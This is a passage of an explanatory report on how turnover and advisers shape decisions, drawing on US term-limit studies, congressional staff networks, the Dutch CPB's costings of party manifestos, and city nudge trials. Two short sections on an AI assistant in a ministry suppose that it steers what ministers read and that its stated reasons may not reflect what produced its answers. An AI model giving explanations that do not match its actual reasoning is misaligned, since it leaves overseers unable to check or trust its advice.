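The political scientists John Carey, Richard Niemi and Lynda Powell first surveyed legislators in 1995, after states had adopted term limits but before the limits had forced anyone out. They wrote to every state senator, about three-quarters of lower-house members and some former members, and 47% replied, according to *Testimony of Lynda W. Powell* (Powell, 2019), given to a US Senate subcommittee. They repeated the survey with Gary Moncrief in 2002, when limits had begun to remove members in 11 states. They sent questionnaires to all 7,430 state legislators, and 40.1% replied, according to the public record of the data, *2002 State Legislative Survey* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2008). They asked members how they spent their time, which sources of information mattered to them, and how much influence party leaders, staff and others had over what the legislature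 did.

For the first survey, the team sorted members into four groups by whether they were veterans or newcomers and whether their state had term limits. New members are inexperienced in every state, so comparing newcomers under limits with newcomers elsewhere separates the effect of the limits from the effect of being new. The team also adjusted for each member's party, chamber and district, since the states that adopted limits differed from the others in many ways.

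In the one result Powell gave in full, members rated how much time they spent getting their district its share of government money, from 1 for "a great deal" to 5 for "hardly any". In states without term limits, newcomers scored 0.17 lower than veterans, so they spent more time on it. Compared with those same veterans, veterans in states with limits scored 0.25 higher and newcomers 0.31 higher. Limits were therefore associated with a shift towards less time on this work, of 0.25 points among veterans and 0.48 among newcomers. The veterans' scores differed even though no limit had yet removed a single member. They still had all their experience, but many of them no longer had a long career in the chamber to protect.

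### Who gained, and when

Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006), in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, reported from the second survey that term limits increased the power of governors and state agencies over legislation and weakened majority party leaders and committee chairs. For this analysis they compared whole chambers that had no limits, had adopted limits that were not yet in force, or were already losing members because of limits.

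Most of the decline in party leaders' influence came as soon as a state adopted term limits. Committee chairs lost some influence then, but much more once members had to leave, which is also when governors and agencies gained influence. Powell suggested that leaders get their way by promising rewards and threatening punishments, which matter less to a member who will soon be gone. Chairs get their way because colleagues trust their knowledge of a subject, and they take that knowledge with them when they leave. On this account, governors and agencies gained because experienced people actually left, not because they were expected to leave.

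*Term Limits in State Legislatures*, by Carey, Niemi and Powell, found signs in the 1995 survey that power was moving to governors, and possibly to legislative staff, before term limits had removed any members. Some of the governors' gain may therefore have come from changed incentives rather than lost experience. *The Limits of Limits*, a 2006 summary of research and reporting in the Wilson Quarterly, reports that many term-limited members hoped for a senior state job afterwards. That hope gave even experienced members a reason to stay on good terms with the executive branch.

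Governors are also a poor example of people who stay. Nearly three-quarters of states limit their governors too, usually to two consecutive terms, and before legislative term limits, a legislature's leaders often held power for far longer than the governor did. So governors, one of the two main winners from faster turnover, were themselves elected leaders who served for a short time. State agencies are a better example. A lobbyist who had once been a legislator said he often went straight to agency heads because they could "outwait and outlast" everyone else.

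### California's budget and Michigan's committees

Some of the best evidence not based on opinion comes from California, where voters passed Proposition 140 in 1990. It limited members to six years in the Assembly, the lower house, and eight in the Senate. In *Adapting to Term Limits*, Cain and Kousser (2004) compared the governor's proposed budget with the legislature's version, line by line, in three policy areas over four budget cycles. After the limits, the legislature rewrote much less of the governor's proposal.

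The legislature also did less to check how the executive spent the money. Cain and Kousser found that legislators attached far fewer requests for information to the budget, and the legislature ordered fewer and narrower audits of agencies. They traced 1,920 bills through four legislative sessions and found that committees in both houses stopped fewer of them than before. The Senate also nearly doubled its use of hijacking, in which senators replace the contents of an Assembly bill. The Senate has more experienced members because former Assembly members often move up to it, and it seems to have gained power at the Assembly's expense.

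These figures reflect influence, as defined earlier, more closely than survey answers do because they track changes to actual texts. But a legislature may leave a governor's budget unchanged because members agree with it, or because the governor guessed what they wanted and included it. The figures also cover only four cycles, so particular governors or the state of the economy could have affected them.

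Proposition 140 limited members' terms and also cut the legislature's spending, and the professional, nonpartisan staff suffered most from the cuts. California lost experienced leaders and many of their experienced advisers at about the same time, so the fall in budget changes cannot show what happens when leaders leave and their advisers stay. The new members coped well in some respects. Those elected in 1996 passed about the same share of their bills in their early years as those elected in 1986, and the bills that became law were no simpler.

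Niemi and Rulison also cite a study by Thad Kousser and John Straayer, who concluded from the budget records of selected other states that term limits had significantly eroded legislatures' independence from governors.

In Michigan, which in 2018 still had the shortest and strictest term limits of the 15 states with them, legislators became less likely to think that overseeing state agencies was their responsibility. *Evaluating the Effects of Term Limits on the Michigan Legislature* (2018), by the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, reports that legislators had relied on local officials for information and guidance, but that the interest groups that recruit candidates later became key sources instead. Such groups usually pick candidates who already agree with them, so this change does not necessarily show newcomers deferring to experienced lobbyists. The council concluded that limits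 had weakened the legislature relative to the executive, but warned that nobody could isolate their effect. Over the same years, Michigan's income per person fell from above average to below average, which would have made governing harder under any rules.

### Staff, lobbyists and agency heads

The journalist Alan Greenblatt, whose reporting The Wilson Quarterly summarised, found little evidence that legislative staff had used turnover to impose their own views, even though they draft the bills and answer new members' questions. One reason is that staff often left as quickly as members did, so in many places there was no long-serving staff for newcomers to defer to. Some legislatures also responded to term limits by hiring more experienced staff, as Niemi and Rulison note. Where that happened, the newcomers' greater dependence on advisers was partly their own choice.

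Turnover both helped and hurt lobbyists. New members needed more information from them, but lobbyists lost friends they had spent years cultivating. Every few years they had to introduce themselves to people who distrusted lobbyists more than the veterans had. According to Niemi and Rulison, this weakened some interests that had owed their disproportionate influence to a long relationship with a powerful member.

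In a 2016 survey described in *Limiting More Than Terms?* (Hardwick 2024), state agency heads reported less frequent requests for information from legislators in states with term limits than in states without them. Kisha Hardwick had expected legislators under term limits to ask more often, to make up for what they did not know. Hardwick emailed 793 heads of state agencies for education, economic development, the environment and social services, and got 110 complete replies. On a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (at least weekly), the frequency of requests averaged 1.16 in states with limits and 1.60 elsewhere. After adjusting for the type of agency and other differences, Hardwick estimated a 5% chance that legislators sought out an agency head every week in a state with limits, and a 12% chance in a state without.

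Agency heads also asked legislators for information less often under term limits, as Hardwick had expected. Once Hardwick had made the same adjustments, the two groups were in touch about as often overall with term limits as without, but they seem to have exchanged less of substance.

The survey was small and had a low response rate. Only 31 of the agency heads who answered the question about legislators' requests worked in states with term limits. Hardwick also asked only about contact with the person in charge, so a new member who telephoned a junior official every day would not appear in the figures. Even so, the result counts against the idea that new members eagerly turn to experienced officials for guidance.

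Agencies may still have more influence when experienced members leave. A member has to know something about a programme to ask a good question about it, and an agency whose proposal nobody questions gets what it wants. Hardwick cites Kroeger (2022), who found that agencies request a larger share of bills where term limits or scarce resources constrain the legislature. But members who will not be there to watch an agency can still limit its influence by writing into law what it must do. Hardwick also cites Vakilifathi (2019), who found that term-limited legislatures wrote laws that gave agencies less discretion.

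### Influence as people perceive it

Most of the case for agencies gaining power rests on what legislators and other insiders believe. Powell described the gain of governors and officials as considerable, but an average survey rating does not show how many decisions changed. Newcomers never saw the legislature before term limits, and veterans who did may miss the old days. According to The Wilson Quarterly, nearly everyone who works in state capitals thinks term limits get in the way of careful lawmaking. People who think so are likely to notice whatever confirms it. Contact can also create an impression of influence. Kelleher and Yackee (2006), whom Hardwick also cites, found that state administrators who heard more often from outside parties thought those parties more influential, whether or not the parties had changed anything.

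Where researchers have a second measure, it often doesn't match the survey. Legislators thought party leaders had lost influence, but Shay (2021), in *Do Term Limits "Limit" the Speaker?*, compared the rules of state legislatures between 1981 and 2015 and found that speakers, who lead the lower houses, had stronger formal powers in states with term limits. In California, leaders also kept roughly the same share of campaign donations, which Cain and Kousser used as a rough guide to power on the theory that donors give to those who can get them results. Perhaps legislators gave speakers more formal power because speakers had lost informal power. In that case both findings could be right, and "influence" would be too broad a word for the survey question.

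The survey also doesn't match the voting record on how members represent their districts. In the survey, term-limited members reported giving more weight to their conscience and the needs of the whole state, and less to their own district. The political scientist Gerald Wright studied votes and found no sign that these members represented their districts less well. Members may have spent less time on local projects and still voted as before, but anyone who had only the survey would probably have expected the votes to change.

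### Staffers who change offices

Congress has no term limits, but staff who move from one member to another provide a more direct test of whether an adviser carries anything over to a new leader. When Barack Obama entered the Senate in 2005, he hired Pete Rouse, who had been chief of staff to Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader. If Rouse's advice made a difference, Obama's record should have become slightly more like Daschle's than we would expect from their party and voters.

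Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, looked for this kind of resemblance in the House. They used employment records for members' personal staff from 1993 onwards and analysed the seven two-year Congresses from 1997 to 2010. They counted two members as linked if the same person had worked for both during the current Congress or the previous two. One set of links included only senior staff, such as chiefs of staff and legislative directors. Another added policy staff, such as legislative assistants.

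They studied two outcomes. One was a legislative effectiveness score, which reflects how many bills a member sponsors, how substantial they are and how far they get. The other was the member's position on a left–right scale calculated from votes. For each outcome they fitted the equation

y = ρWy + Xβ + ε

Here y is the list of members' scores, and Wy gives each member the average score of the colleagues they are linked to. Xβ covers other things that affect the score, such as seniority and majority status when the score measures effectiveness, or party and the district's presidential vote when it measures voting position. Whatever remains unexplained is ε. The number of interest is ρ. If ρ is 0.04 and a member's linked colleagues score one point higher on average, the member's predicted score rises by 0.04 points.

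A positive ρ could arise without any influence, because staff look for bosses like their last one and members hire from offices like their own. Montgomery and Nyhan tried to detect this in two ways. First, they linked members through lower-level staff with no policy or constituency role. These staff probably also choose like-minded offices but have little chance to affect bills or votes, so if choice fully explained the resemblance between members, these links should show it just as strongly. Second, they linked members who would share a senior staffer in one of the next two Congresses but had not yet done so. A staffer cannot have influenced an office before arriving, so any resemblance at that stage must have another cause.

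| Outcome | Members linked by | Estimate of ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Senior staff | 0.043 | 0.010 to 0.096 |
| Effectiveness | Senior and policy staff | 0.013 | −0.015 to 0.037 |
| Effectiveness | Lower-level staff (check) | −0.016 | −0.070 to 0.027 |
| Effectiveness | Future senior staff (check) | 0.027 | −0.033 to 0.071 |
| Voting position | Senior staff | −0.003 | −0.029 to 0.020 |
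| Voting position | Senior and policy staff | 0.028 | 0.013 to 0.047 |
| Voting position | Lower-level staff (check) | 0.006 | −0.016 to 0.067 |

Senior staff seem to carry some effectiveness from one office to the next, and the wider group that includes policy staff seems to carry over a little of how the previous member voted. Montgomery and Nyhan find this difference plausible because chiefs of staff negotiate with other offices, while policy staff brief members on hundreds of votes, many of them obscure. This resembles the earlier guess that ministers' advisers matter most on decisions the minister has no time for, but Montgomery and Nyhan did not compare obscure votes with prominent ones.

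The checks only partly rule out like-minded hiring, which could account for a good deal of the resemblance in effectiveness. The estimate for future senior staff is more than half the size of the main estimate, and its interval includes the main estimate. For voting, the authors could not run the check on future staff because members' positions barely change from one Congress to the next. They advised caution about reading the results as entirely causal.

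The effects are also small. Montgomery and Nyhan illustrate the spillover in effectiveness with the Congress of 2003–04, in which becoming a committee chair raised a member's own score by about 1.85 points and, through staff links, added about 0.44 points for others. That Congress had the largest ρ of the seven, at 0.193. With the average ρ of 0.043, the spillover would be about 0.08, on a scale where members typically differ by about 1.5. In their voting example, a difference of 0.176 in one member's position was associated with a shift of 0.009 for linked colleagues, while the standard deviation among Democrats was 0.474.

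A small average may hide a few very influential advisers, and the method cannot detect a staffer's influence on a member who shares staff with nobody. Only 12% of senior and policy staff held such a job with more than one member, and fewer than 50 people out of nearly 13,000 worked for both parties. Members also chose to hire the staff who moved to their offices. A minister who inherits a department's AI assistant has not chosen it, and her predecessor may have belonged to another party, so congressional staff are an imperfect guide to her situation. Studies that follow officials from post to post, covered in a later section, can reveal more about individual influence.

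### Leaving the proposal as it stands

When experienced members left, legislatures became worse at revising and checking what other people proposed. California's legislators changed fewer lines of the governor's budget and ordered fewer audits. If Hardwick's respondents are right, term-limited members also asked agency heads fewer questions. Letting proposals through in this way is a kind of deference, but it requires no special respect for the people who wrote them. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than "newcomers defer to those who stay".

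Length of service did not predict who benefited. Long-serving lobbyists had mixed results, while governors, who often leave after eight years, gained. Governors have powers that matter more when legislators are inexperienced. In many states the governor writes the budget proposal, so the governor's figures become the default, and most governors can veto single items in what the legislature passes. Overriding a veto usually takes three-fifths or two-thirds of the votes. Butcher (2020), in *Testing the Limit*, notes that New York's legislature once went a hundred years without overriding one. Agencies usually lack a veto, but they know how their programmes work and what they cost, and few outsiders can check this information. A new agency head has most of that advantage from the first day, because it comes with the office and its files.

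There is also little sign that agencies' influence accumulates. Two surveys seven years apart can show that agencies gained influence when term limits took effect, but not whether they gained more with each new group of members. Butcher interviewed 101 state legislators roughly two decades after the limits began and concluded that legislatures had largely adapted. Committees in some states with strict limits now held bills longer than committees in states without limits, because members first had to learn the subject. They still stopped fewer bills, which left more for the governor to decide. Legislatures also set up training programmes, and California and Arkansas changed their rules so that members could spend all their permitted years in one chamber. This looks more like a single shift followed by partial recovery than like influence that grows each time leaders change.

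An AI assistant in a ministry cannot veto decisions or offer jobs. Any advantage it has over a new minister must come from controlling what she can find out and writing the draft she starts with, so its advantage depends largely on whether she has anyone else to ask. Cain and Kousser recommended giving California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on the budget, a larger role and restoring its former staffing. The office outlasts the members it serves, but its permanence alone is not a reason to fear it, because its analysts work for the legislators and can tell them which lines of the governor's budget to question. A minister whose only guide to her department is an assistant that searches the department's own papers has no one to give her that kind of advice.

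## The Dutch planning bureau and its model of the economy

The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB, its Dutch initials) is an independent government agency founded in 1945. It resembles California's Legislative Analyst's Office, and Dutch politicians can consult it before they hold any office. Its economists began calculating what parties' plans would cost and how they would affect the economy before the 1986 election. The CPB has no authority over any budget, but the same agency, using successive versions of its models, has now advised the parties behind four decades of coalitions.

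The first edition of the series CPB calls "Charted Choices" in English covered three parties in 25 pages. The twelfth, *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025), covers ten parties in 308 pages.

### From a promise to an arrow

The CPB works from a list of measures that each party submits separately from its manifesto. The measures are specific enough to calculate, such as a new tax rate and the income at which it starts. In 2025 CPB staff gave parties more help than before in turning intentions into measures, on the understanding that the party chose the aim and staff helped only with the details.

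Staff compare each measure with a *baseline*, the CPB's projection of what will happen if policy does not change. They discuss a first estimate of the budget effects with the party, which may then make limited changes. Next they run the whole package through several models. Saffier 3.0, a set of equations describing the Dutch economy, estimates growth, wages, prices and unemployment over a government's four-year term. Mimosi calculates how households' purchasing power changes. Micsim estimates how many hours people will work once they have fully adjusted to new taxes and benefits. Where no model fits, staff rely on published research, and they sometimes use their judgement to correct a model's results. The party sees the full results and may revise its package a second time.

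Everything up to this point is confidential. The CPB then publishes the final measures with the amount each would cost or raise, and summarises some of the effects on a five-point scale that runs from two downward arrows to two upward arrows. In 2023 it issued the rules on 2 August and the results on 8 November, two weeks before the vote.

The CPB warns readers not to treat the results as forecasts. It assumes that the government can introduce every measure within four years, even when the tax authority would need much longer to change its systems. It does this to show what parties intend and to make their plans comparable.

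### Who took part in 2025

DutchNews.nl's *How do Dutch political parties aim to boost spending on defence?* (2025) lists the ten parties that submitted plans: GroenLinks-PvdA (an alliance of greens and Labour), the VVD (conservative liberals), D66 (progressive liberals), the CDA (Christian Democrats), NSC, BBB, SGP, ChristenUnie, Volt and JA21. Six parties that later won seats did not submit plans: Geert Wilders's far-right PVV, Forum voor Democratie, Denk, the Party for the Animals, the Socialist Party and 50PLUS. Together these six took 44 of the 150 seats, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 Dutch general election*. The PVV alone won 26, as many as D66.

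Participation is voluntary. The university newspaper Ad Valvas reported that the Socialists took part in 2021 but have declined since the 2023 election. BIJ1 (2022), a small left-wing party that refused at an earlier election, argued that the CPB's models predict poorly, are ideological, and cannot handle a change of the whole economic system. It also thought the exercise replaced politics with bookkeeping. The parties that stayed out in 2025 may have had different reasons, such as avoiding an embarrassing total.

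Some critics think that refusing to submit plans puts a party at a serious disadvantage. An opinion article, Wynia's Week's *Het doorrekenen van verkiezingsprogramma's komt voort uit een dwaas maakbaarheidsgeloof*, claimed in 2023 that only parties with the CPB's stamp could really compete for a place in government. The coalition formed after that year's election is strong evidence against this, because of its four members (the PVV, the VVD, NSC and BBB), only the VVD had submitted its plans.

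The CPB's coverage has also shrunk. *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025* (Overvest, Meijerink and Messelink, 2022), the CPB's own review of its 2021 edition, reports that the first ten editions covered parties that had won between 81% and 100% of the seats at the previous election. The 2025 edition covered parties that had won 66%. So although the exercise has become longer and more detailed, parties have not become steadily more dependent on it.

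### The figures in coalition talks

No Dutch party comes near a majority, so several must agree on a joint programme after each election. Overvest and colleagues interviewed people from parties and ministries, who found the published list of measures useful in these negotiations. Negotiators can look up what a tax change would raise instead of each bringing their own estimate.

Once coalition parties have an agreement, they can ask the CPB to cost that too. The CPB did this in 2024 for a coalition in which most parties had not had their manifestos costed. It used roughly the same method as for manifestos, but it counted measures of any size and no longer assumed that they would all be phased in at the same gradual pace. A party that doesn't submit its manifesto to the CPB may therefore still have to deal with the CPB's figures once it is in government.

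After the 2025 election, D66, the VVD and the CDA asked for a costing of their coalition agreement. The CPB and the PBL (the government's environmental planning bureau) published it as *Analyse coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026). The agreement's own budget table, D66, VVD and CDA's *Budgettaire tabel*, puts extra defence spending at €19.3 billion a year in the long run, the same figure the CPB had used for all three parties before the election. The figure follows from NATO's spending target, so the match shows that the negotiators started from a shared number, but not that the CPB persuaded them to spend the money.

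### How an assumption changes the result

In 2025 Volt and JA21 proposed replacing nearly all Dutch income-related allowances and tax credits with a single household allowance. The CPB found that this would simplify the system but weaken the incentive to do paid work, so people would eventually work fewer hours. The size of that effect depends on how strongly people respond when work pays less.

Economists measure this response with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in hours worked for each 1% change in what an hour of work adds to a person's income. Suppose a reform of this kind lowers that amount by 5% on average. If the elasticity is 0.1, hours fall by 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%. The CPB counts each 0.1% of hours as about 8,400 full-time jobs, so the loss is about 42,000 jobs. The CPB's employment arrow stays level for changes of less than 1%, points down for a fall of 1% to 3%, and becomes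 a double arrow for a larger fall.

| Assumed elasticity | Change in hours worked | Equivalent in full-time jobs | Published arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5% | −42,000 | Level |
| 0.3 | −1.5% | −126,000 | Down |
| 0.7 | −3.5% | −294,000 | Double down |

The 5% and the elasticities are invented for illustration, and Micsim does far more than one multiplication. But the calculation shows how the same reform could look harmless or very damaging depending on the elasticity, which few voters will ever look up. The elasticity is also hardest to estimate for reforms like this one. Most of the CPB's models use past data and work best for limited changes to existing policy, so a party that wants to adjust the present system gets a more reliable figure than one that wants to replace it.

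Health care provides a real example. Dutch law entitles people to care that keeps up with medical science, so new treatments enter the basic insurance package without any political decision. This is a default in the sense used earlier. Parties could propose reversing it, so that treatments that make care more expensive would enter only if the government chose to admit them. The CPB estimated that this would eventually save up to €7.7 billion a year. Because the effect was uncertain, it capped the saving at half of the growth in health spending that it attributes to rising incomes and other causes. The maximum saving would have been about €3.9 billion if the CPB had set the cap at a quarter, and about €11.6 billion at three-quarters.

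Seven of the ten parties chose to close the package or to hold back quality improvements in nursing homes, which would also save a lot of money. They needed money for defence and may have chosen the same cuts whatever the exact estimate. But a measure that saved €11.6 billion would have attracted them more than one that saved €3.9 billion, and the difference would have come entirely from the cap.

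The baseline also affects which plans look like cuts. It included a rise of €16.1 billion in health spending by 2030. The CDA's plans allowed a rise of €10.5 billion, so the CDA could count a saving of €5.6 billion while spending more every year. Some people whom Overvest and colleagues interviewed thought the health baseline was too high, or that it favoured health over other spending. In 2021 the CPB began showing parties' totals with the baseline included, which makes it easier to see that spending still rises.

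### Writing plans for the model

Parties know roughly how the CPB will judge a proposal, so they can change it before submitting it. Dutch critics call this gaming, but Overvest and colleagues defend some of it. They argue that if the models describe the economy well, a party that designs its plans to score well will end up with better plans. In their view, gaming does harm when a party exploits an unrealistic feature of a model, and CPB staff look for and correct such weaknesses. This defence is reasonable, but it works only as far as the models cover what matters, because a party can also improve its score by dropping a good proposal whose benefits the CPB does not count.

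There is fairly good evidence that some parties prepare one plan for voters and another for the CPB. People interviewed for the 2022 review said that parties sometimes submitted measures they did not really support, or held back ones they did. *Inventarisatie van standpunten over kernenergie in de programma's van politieke partijen* (2025), by the campaign group Laka, compared parties' manifestos with the packages they submitted. It found that the CDA, D66, Volt and ChristenUnie supported nuclear power in their manifestos but took billions from it in their packages. Laka opposes nuclear power, so it had a motive to look for such differences, but anyone can check its comparison. DutchNews.nl reported that the television programme Nieuwsuur found that JA21's submission also differed significantly from its manifesto, for example on a promise to abolish the flight tax.

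If anything, these mismatches suggest that parties left their manifestos as they were and treated the costing as a separate task, not that expected scores changed what they wanted to do. Parties also borrow from the lists of policy options that the CPB publishes, with estimated effects, between elections, and this is better evidence of influence on the proposals themselves. More than a third of roughly 550 such options appeared in the 2021 packages. But a ready-made list saves work and may contain ideas that parties already liked, so this figure cannot show how many proposals would have been different without the lists.

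The CPB could measure part of its own influence, because it knows what each party first submitted, what it showed the party, and what the party then changed. It has said that parties sometimes drop or redesign measures when the calculations reveal effects they did not intend. Outsiders cannot count these changes because the exchanges are confidential. CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025* (2021) justifies the confidentiality on the grounds that parties have no complex economic models of their own and need a chance to adjust after seeing the first results. Parties would probably be less frank if their first attempts became public. An auditor could avoid this problem by asking for the number and direction of the revisions without the parties' names.

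Even the confidential files would not include proposals that parties expected to get a bad result and dropped before submitting. This is *influence through anticipation*, in which somebody changes a proposal because of the verdict they expect from an adviser. To detect it, an auditor would need the parties' early drafts, or a comparison with similar parties that had no costing to prepare for.

Anticipation of the CPB's figures may also have made Dutch policy more complicated. Pieter Omtzigt, an MP who later founded NSC, argued that politicians made policy more complex by adjusting it to the CPB's purchasing-power charts. For instance, if a chart shows single pensioners losing a little purchasing power, politicians can add a small tax credit to bring them back above zero. After some years the tax system is full of such credits. The CPB accepted that this risk existed, and in 2019 it changed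 how it presented the figures, partly for this reason.

### What the calculations leave out

In 2025 the CPB ignored most measures that would change the budget by less than €200 million, up from €100 million in 2023 (CPB, 2023), so a rural bus grant would probably be left out. The CPB also excluded anything that only the European Union could decide, and it declined to calculate some complex measures it had not costed before. For some of these, it agreed with the party to calculate a simpler version. These limits make the work manageable in the few weeks available, but they put unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage.

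Other effects are missing because nobody has a good way to quantify them. When the CPB assesses how attractive the country is to investors, it leaves out public safety, the rule of law, the speed of permits and congestion on the electricity grid, although it regards some of these as very important. Its purchasing-power figures exclude what households gain directly from subsidies for insulation or electric cars. If a party wants to spend money on such things, the tables will show the cost but little or none of the benefit.

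The CPB has corrected some omissions after complaints. Its 2021 edition counted the cost of education and science but not the possible returns, and Overvest and colleagues recorded this as a common criticism. By 2025 the CPB was using a separate model to judge whether a party's education plans would make people more skilled, and it published the result as an arrow. GroenLinks-PvdA, D66, Volt and JA21 all improved on the baseline, so they could point to a gain that the 2021 edition would have left out.

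### Shared figures and published methods

Most of the parties and officials interviewed for the 2022 review thought the exercise was worth keeping. It makes parties say exactly what they would do, and a party cannot make its plans look affordable by assuming fast economic growth, because the CPB uses the same economic starting point for everyone. CPB staff also check in broad terms whether measures are legal and workable. Some parties thought these checks were too strict, while ministries thought they were sometimes too lenient.

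Shared figures do not settle arguments between parties. In the 2025 campaign Frans Timmermans, who led GroenLinks-PvdA, used CPB figures to attack the VVD, saying its plans would put more than 150,000 people into poverty while his own would lift 170,000 out of it. Jaspers (2025), in *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau*, complained that every party can find some measure on which it does best. That is true, but opponents can at least look up the same table and see what the party left out.

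The CPB publishes its rules before each exercise, along with descriptions of its main models, and it lists every measure it has costed. Outsiders have used this material to challenge the CPB. *De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA*, an opinion article in Wynia's Week, objected that the CPB assumes the same underlying trend in economic growth for all parties, which hides the benefit of plans that would raise it. The CPB does capture some of these differences, because it estimates each party's long-run effect on hours worked. But the critic could still identify a particular step and explain the objection to it. Three academics from outside the CPB also gave their views for the 2022 review, although CPB staff chose what to report and wrote the conclusions.

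Members of parliament can question the CPB directly. In written questions about the latest coalition agreement, members of the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2026), asked how the CPB expected people to change their behaviour if taxes on workers rose. They also asked what a full tax on capital gains would cost, and the published answer was that the CPB had made no estimate.

All this helps mainly people who already know some economics. Journalists who covered the 2021 edition found it readable but dense, and most of those interviewed thought the general public would struggle with it. Publication is therefore a useful safeguard only if some people have the time, skill and motive to check the work. Dutch parties have a motive at every election, because they may lose votes through a rival's error.

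### Influence without an aim

*Charted Choices 2022-2025* explains that the CPB gives no opinion on parties' choices, but the CPB can still influence them. If a party drops a household allowance from its plans because it expects a downward arrow, the CPB has influenced the party, even though nobody at the CPB wanted to prevent the reform. It may also have influenced the next government, whose ministers will never see the proposal. An audit that examined only the advice reaching leaders would miss this influence.

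The same could happen around an embedded AI assistant. Suppose the assistant summarises every proposal for the minister, and officials know that its summaries usually give the cost and rarely mention benefits that are hard to count. The official in charge of the bus grant would soon learn to put passenger numbers first and leave out the pensioners who would otherwise be stuck at home. The assistant might then summarise the paper accurately, but the minister would not read about the pensioners. Frequent changes of model could weaken this effect, since officials would have less time to learn what each one tends to pick out. But officials could test their drafts on the assistant as often as they liked. They could revise in private, as the Dutch parties do, but nothing would be published afterwards.

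Assumptions are much harder to find in a language model than in the CPB's equations. An economist who doubts an elasticity of 0.3 can change it to 0.1, run the calculation again and see whether the result changes. A language model's answer depends on billions of weights, none of which is labelled "response of working hours to taxes". If a minister asks the model for its reasons, the reasons it generates may not describe what produced the answer. Researchers can vary the question and look for patterns in the replies, and a later section describes political leanings measured this way. These patterns can show that a model leans in some direction, but they don't reveal an assumption that a critic could dispute.

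The contrast is only partial, because CPB staff also use judgement that isn't in the model's equations. A department could gain some of the CPB's openness by having its assistant take figures only from published models and record which version it used. Anyone could then check the numbers in a draft, but not the assistant's reasons for putting one in the first paragraph and leaving another out.

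## What thirty American cities kept after seventy-three trials

Many Dutch parties go back to the CPB before every election, so its economists can make the same point to each new group of politicians. Other advisers recommend a change once and move on, and any influence they still have five years later comes from the forms and letters that the organisation still uses. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) measures how much of one adviser's work survived in this way. It follows up on 30 American cities that had tested redesigned letters and messages, and records which changes they kept.

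### Letters about fines

The adviser was the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies research on behaviour to public services. It designed *nudges*, small changes to wording or layout meant to get people to do something without forcing or paying them. In one trial, a city tested whether a simplified letter would get more people to pay overdue traffic fines. It randomly chose who got the simplified letter and who got the usual one, then counted how many in each group paid within three months. Other trials encouraged businesses to register online or reminded police applicants to turn up for their exam.

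The team and 67 city departments ran 73 such trials, nearly all between 2015 and 2019. On average, a nudge added 1.9 percentage points to the share of people who did what the city wanted, from a base of about 15%.

These changes should have been easy for cities to keep. City staff had helped design them, and lawyers and communications teams had dealt with objections before each trial began. Afterwards, the team presented the results to each city and gave it a short report in plain language. When a report explicitly recommended what to do, the team based that recommendation mainly on whether the improvement was statistically significant, meaning too large to easily explain by chance.

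Nobody had recorded what the cities did after the trials, so from March 2021 DellaVigna and colleagues contacted every department, which took a year and an average of four exchanges with each. They asked for the current letter and compared it with the versions in the trial. They counted a nudge as adopted if the city had used it at any time after the trial, even if the city later stopped, for instance because of the pandemic. The figures therefore show how many nudges entered ordinary use, and may overstate how many were still in use several years later.

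### Old letters and new ones

The cities adopted 20 of the 73 nudges (27%). The most important factor was whether the city had already been sending the letter or message before the trial. Cities adopted 14 of the 21 nudges that changed an existing communication (67%) and 6 of the 52 that used a new communication set up for the trial (12%).

The strength of the evidence mattered much less. Cities adopted 30% of the nudges that produced a significant improvement and 25% of the rest. The percentages in the paper allow a finer breakdown:

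| | Significant improvement in the trial | No significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Existing communication | 9 of 10 adopted | 5 of 11 adopted |
| New communication | 1 of 23 adopted | 5 of 29 adopted |

So cities did respond to the evidence on existing letters, although the groups are so small that a few different decisions would change this finding. They didn't respond to the evidence on new communications, and dropped both of the ones that had raised the outcome by more than 20 points.

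Before publishing, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people to predict the results. Most were researchers, and some worked for nudge units or governments. On average, they predicted 32% overall adoption, which was close, but they were wrong about the reasons. A brief by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024), also titled *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, reports that the forecasters expected cities to adopt 47% of the nudges that produced a significant improvement and only 11% of those that had no effect or a harmful one. They also expected 41% adoption for existing communications and 30% for new ones, a gap of 11 points, when the actual gap was 55. Government workers came closer, predicting a gap of 22 points.

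Assuming the effects in the trials lasted, adopting every nudge that helped would have improved outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points, compared with 0.89 points from the cities' actual choices. Nearly all of the difference came from new communications.

### Why the new letters stopped

Money does not seem to explain the gap between existing and new communications. A city that already sends a letter has a budget for printing and postage, while a new letter needs fresh funds every year. If that were the reason, the gap should have been much smaller for emails and text messages, which cost almost nothing to send, but it was nearly the same as for paper.

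DellaVigna and colleagues prefer an explanation they call *organisational inertia*. A city has to decide whether to send a message and then what it should say. With an existing letter, somebody already has the job of sending it, so changing the text takes little effort. With a new letter, somebody has to find the staff time and the list of addresses again, which doesn't happen unless a manager makes it a priority. The records fit this account well, because cities that didn't adopt a new communication always sent nothing rather than a differently worded version.

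This kind of inertia still involves staff time and attention, so the comparison of email with paper rules out only the cost of materials as an explanation. No one randomly assigned which nudges went into existing letters, and the departments that already wrote to residents may have been better run. The gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, but only ten cities had both kinds, and the comparison can't rule out differences between departments. With every available control, the estimated gap was 60 points, with a standard error of 15, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

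The researchers also asked officials what would help them to adopt successful nudges. Officials said priority from decision-makers would help most, and reminders and stronger evidence least. But reminders may help more than they think. Agte, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives, Evidence, and Reminders for Bureaucrats*, studied schools in the Dominican Republic after the education ministry had ordered them to run a programme that had worked in an earlier trial. Only 37% of the schools that got no extra help verifiably ran it. Showing head teachers the research made no difference, but extra reminder calls raised the figure by 20 percentage points. Schools that had run the programme during the earlier trial were no more likely to run it again.

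### When the people who ran the trial had left

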